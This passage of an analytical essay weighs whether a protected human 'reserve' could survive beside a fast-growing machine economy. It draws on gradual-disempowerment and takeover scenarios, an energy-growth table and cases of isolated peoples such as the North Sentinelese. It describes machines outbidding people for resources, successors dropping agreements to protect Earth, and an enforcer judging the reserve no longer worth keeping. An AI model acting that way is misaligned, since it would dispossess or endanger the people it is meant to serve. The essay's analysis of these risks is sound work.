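Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but gradually lose influence, and a more extreme one, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the extreme version, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop maintaining things that only humans use. Owners of old equipment already lose suppliers in this way when a chipmaker drops a part because its larger customers no longer buy it. A reserve might avoid this problem by producing its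 own food and medicine, but it would need land and energy to do so.

Assadi's argument is a partial reply, because it gives machines a reason to protect people they don't need. The treatment of pensioners offers some support for it. Most no longer work, yet rich countries' governments spend more on them than on almost anyone else. But younger voters love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Machines may feel no such affection, so the comparison depends on whether machines expect to become obsolete.

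Many governments that live on oil revenue need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money. Good institutions can therefore survive a change in where a government's money comes from, at least if they exist before the change. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show that a government would keep serving people it didn't need.

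### How long a protected Earth might last

The online essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* borrows its scenario from Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*, in which machines and uploaded minds trade through a system called Economics 2.0 that ordinary humans can't take part in. In the essay's scenario, the first very capable machines are fairly kind, defences against runaway machines work, and there is an agreement to leave the Earth alone. The essay's author still expects most biological humans to die out within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

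The reasoning resembles Bostrom's version of the selection argument, in which the software minds that multiply fastest come to own most things. They can expand peacefully while the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter and energy. Once these run out, the Earth is one of the few things left to take. By then, the machines that agreed to protect it will have had many generations of successors, which may not care about the agreement.

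How long the unclaimed resources last depends on the rate of growth. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 19 trillion watts. If energy use kept doubling from there, it would reach two limits:

| Energy use doubles every | Waste heat on Earth warms it as much as the carbon dioxide added so far | Energy use equals the Sun's entire output |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (about 2% growth a year) | After about 210 years | After about 1,500 years |
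| Year | After about 6 years | After about 44 years |
| Month | After about 6 months | After less than 4 years |

Yearly doubling fits the essay's range, while growth at today's rate would give the reserve many centuries. The figures in the heat column apply only if all the machines stay on Earth. If they did, their waste heat would harm the reserve long before they ran out of energy, even if nobody crossed the boundary. Property law would not obviously prevent this, since nobody owns the climate. Machines could avoid the problem by moving most of their work into space.

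The Earth also receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine society with even a slight wish to keep humans alive could leave the planet alone and lose very little sunlight. This is a good reason to doubt the essay's forecast. But all the machines would have to show restraint, or the ones that did would have to stop the others.

The author accepts that they might do so if those that still cared formed a strong enough alliance. It might have to happen within about a year, which at machine speed could be a thousand years of change. A commenter thought it was a mistake to plan so far ahead. He argued that someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have foreseen all its consequences, and that trying to control them might have made matters worse. This is a reason to be modest about plans, but he did not claim that muddling through would probably end well.

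The figure of 10 to 80 years is a guess, and the author admits to being unsure of the whole argument. The point about growing pressure does not depend on the figure. A reserve that takes few resources to protect at first still has to stay protected through every later change in who holds power and what they want.

### Peoples who live in isolation

The nearest things to such a reserve today are the lands of peoples who avoid contact with the outside world. India's North Sentinel Island is about the size of Manhattan. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there by hunting, fishing and gathering, though nobody has been able to count them properly. In 1880 a British officer took six islanders away, and two soon died. Indian officials later visited with coconuts and other gifts, but stopped in the 1990s. India now forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles of the island.

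The islanders defend themselves too. In 2018 they killed John Chau, an American missionary whom fishermen had taken to the island illegally. In 2025 Indian police arrested another American, who had landed there briefly. The islanders' arrows could not stop a navy, so they depend on India to leave them alone and keep others away. India gives up little by doing this, because the island has no known resource that anyone badly wants.

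Isolated peoples elsewhere are in more danger. In October 2025 Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, counted at least 196 isolated groups in ten countries, most of them in the Amazon. It warned that half could disappear within ten years if governments and companies did not act. It said logging threatened nearly 65% of the groups and mining about 40%. A campaign group has reason to stress the danger, and people who hide from outsiders are hard to count. Funai, Brazil's agency for indigenous peoples, has records of about 114 groups in Brazil but has confirmed fewer than 30.

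Companies are mining nickel on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, in the forest of the Hongana Manyawa, several hundred of whom avoid contact with outsiders. Nickel is used in stainless steel and electric car batteries. The people who buy the cars have nothing against the Hongana Manyawa, and most have never heard of them.

A government that protects one isolated people may still put pressure on another. India plans a large port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, in the same territory as North Sentinel. Great Nicobar is home to the Shompen, a few hundred hunter-gatherers who mostly avoid outsiders. The government says it will protect them, but it also wants a port near one of the world's busiest shipping routes.

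Humans beside a machine economy would have some advantages over these peoples. They would know what was happening outside, could speak to the machines, and could negotiate before the machines became much stronger. But isolated peoples have defenders among the outsiders, including campaigners, judges and voters who can imagine being in their place, and machines might not feel that sympathy. India's economy also grows slowly enough, at a few per cent a year, that the 1956 law protecting North Sentinel still deals with familiar kinds of boats and visitors. And while a few hundred people can live on what an island provides, eight billion need modern farming and industry.

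### What would bind the enforcer?

A guarantee seems to require an enforcer stronger than any party that might want to break into the reserve. North Sentinel has no such protector, since the United States could take the island from India. The United States has no wish to, and that is enough for the island to have a good record of being left alone, and perhaps for a forecast that this will continue. A guarantee would have to hold even if the United States changed its mind. The enforcer could be an alliance, such as Assadi's property owners acting together against a thief, as long as the members who stayed loyal were always stronger than those who left.

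The enforcer would have to keep up with the fastest developers. If it began a thousand times as strong as its strongest rival and then stopped developing, a rival whose strength doubled every month would catch up in ten months. But if the enforcer keeps developing, the pressures that change the fastest developers may change it too.

If nobody is stronger than the enforcer, nobody can make it keep its promise. Adding a second enforcer to control the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to control the second. Bostrom's singleton has the same weakness. A guarantee that the reserve will last, whatever the fast side does, is therefore only a forecast that the enforcer will keep wanting to protect it.

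Designers could try to give the enforcer a permanent goal of keeping the reserve. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* calls for a safeguard that is powerful enough to stop dangerous expansion and wise enough to allow other changes. The paper reports Hanson's objection that this would take an absurd amount of power and could bring stagnation. An enforcer that can use its judgement might eventually decide that the reserve is no longer worth keeping, while one that follows fixed rules might miss a threat its designers did not foresee.

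Dividing enforcement among several enforcers would help if they were independent. Suppose there are seven, any four can overrule the other three, and each has a 2% chance of turning against the reserve in a given year. If the loyal ones can repair any that turn before the next year, the chance of losing the reserve is about 1 in 190,000 a year, compared with 1 in 50 for a single enforcer. But enforcers that companies trained in similar ways might share a hidden flaw, and all of them would have the same incentive to turn if the Earth became valuable. If a shared flaw had a 1 in 200 chance of appearing each year, the risk would be roughly a thousand times higher.

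Humans might instead hold something the enforcer needs, much as Plan A would use data centres as hostages. This would work only while the enforcer could neither seize the hostage nor replace it. An enforcer that kept ahead of every other machine would probably learn to do both.
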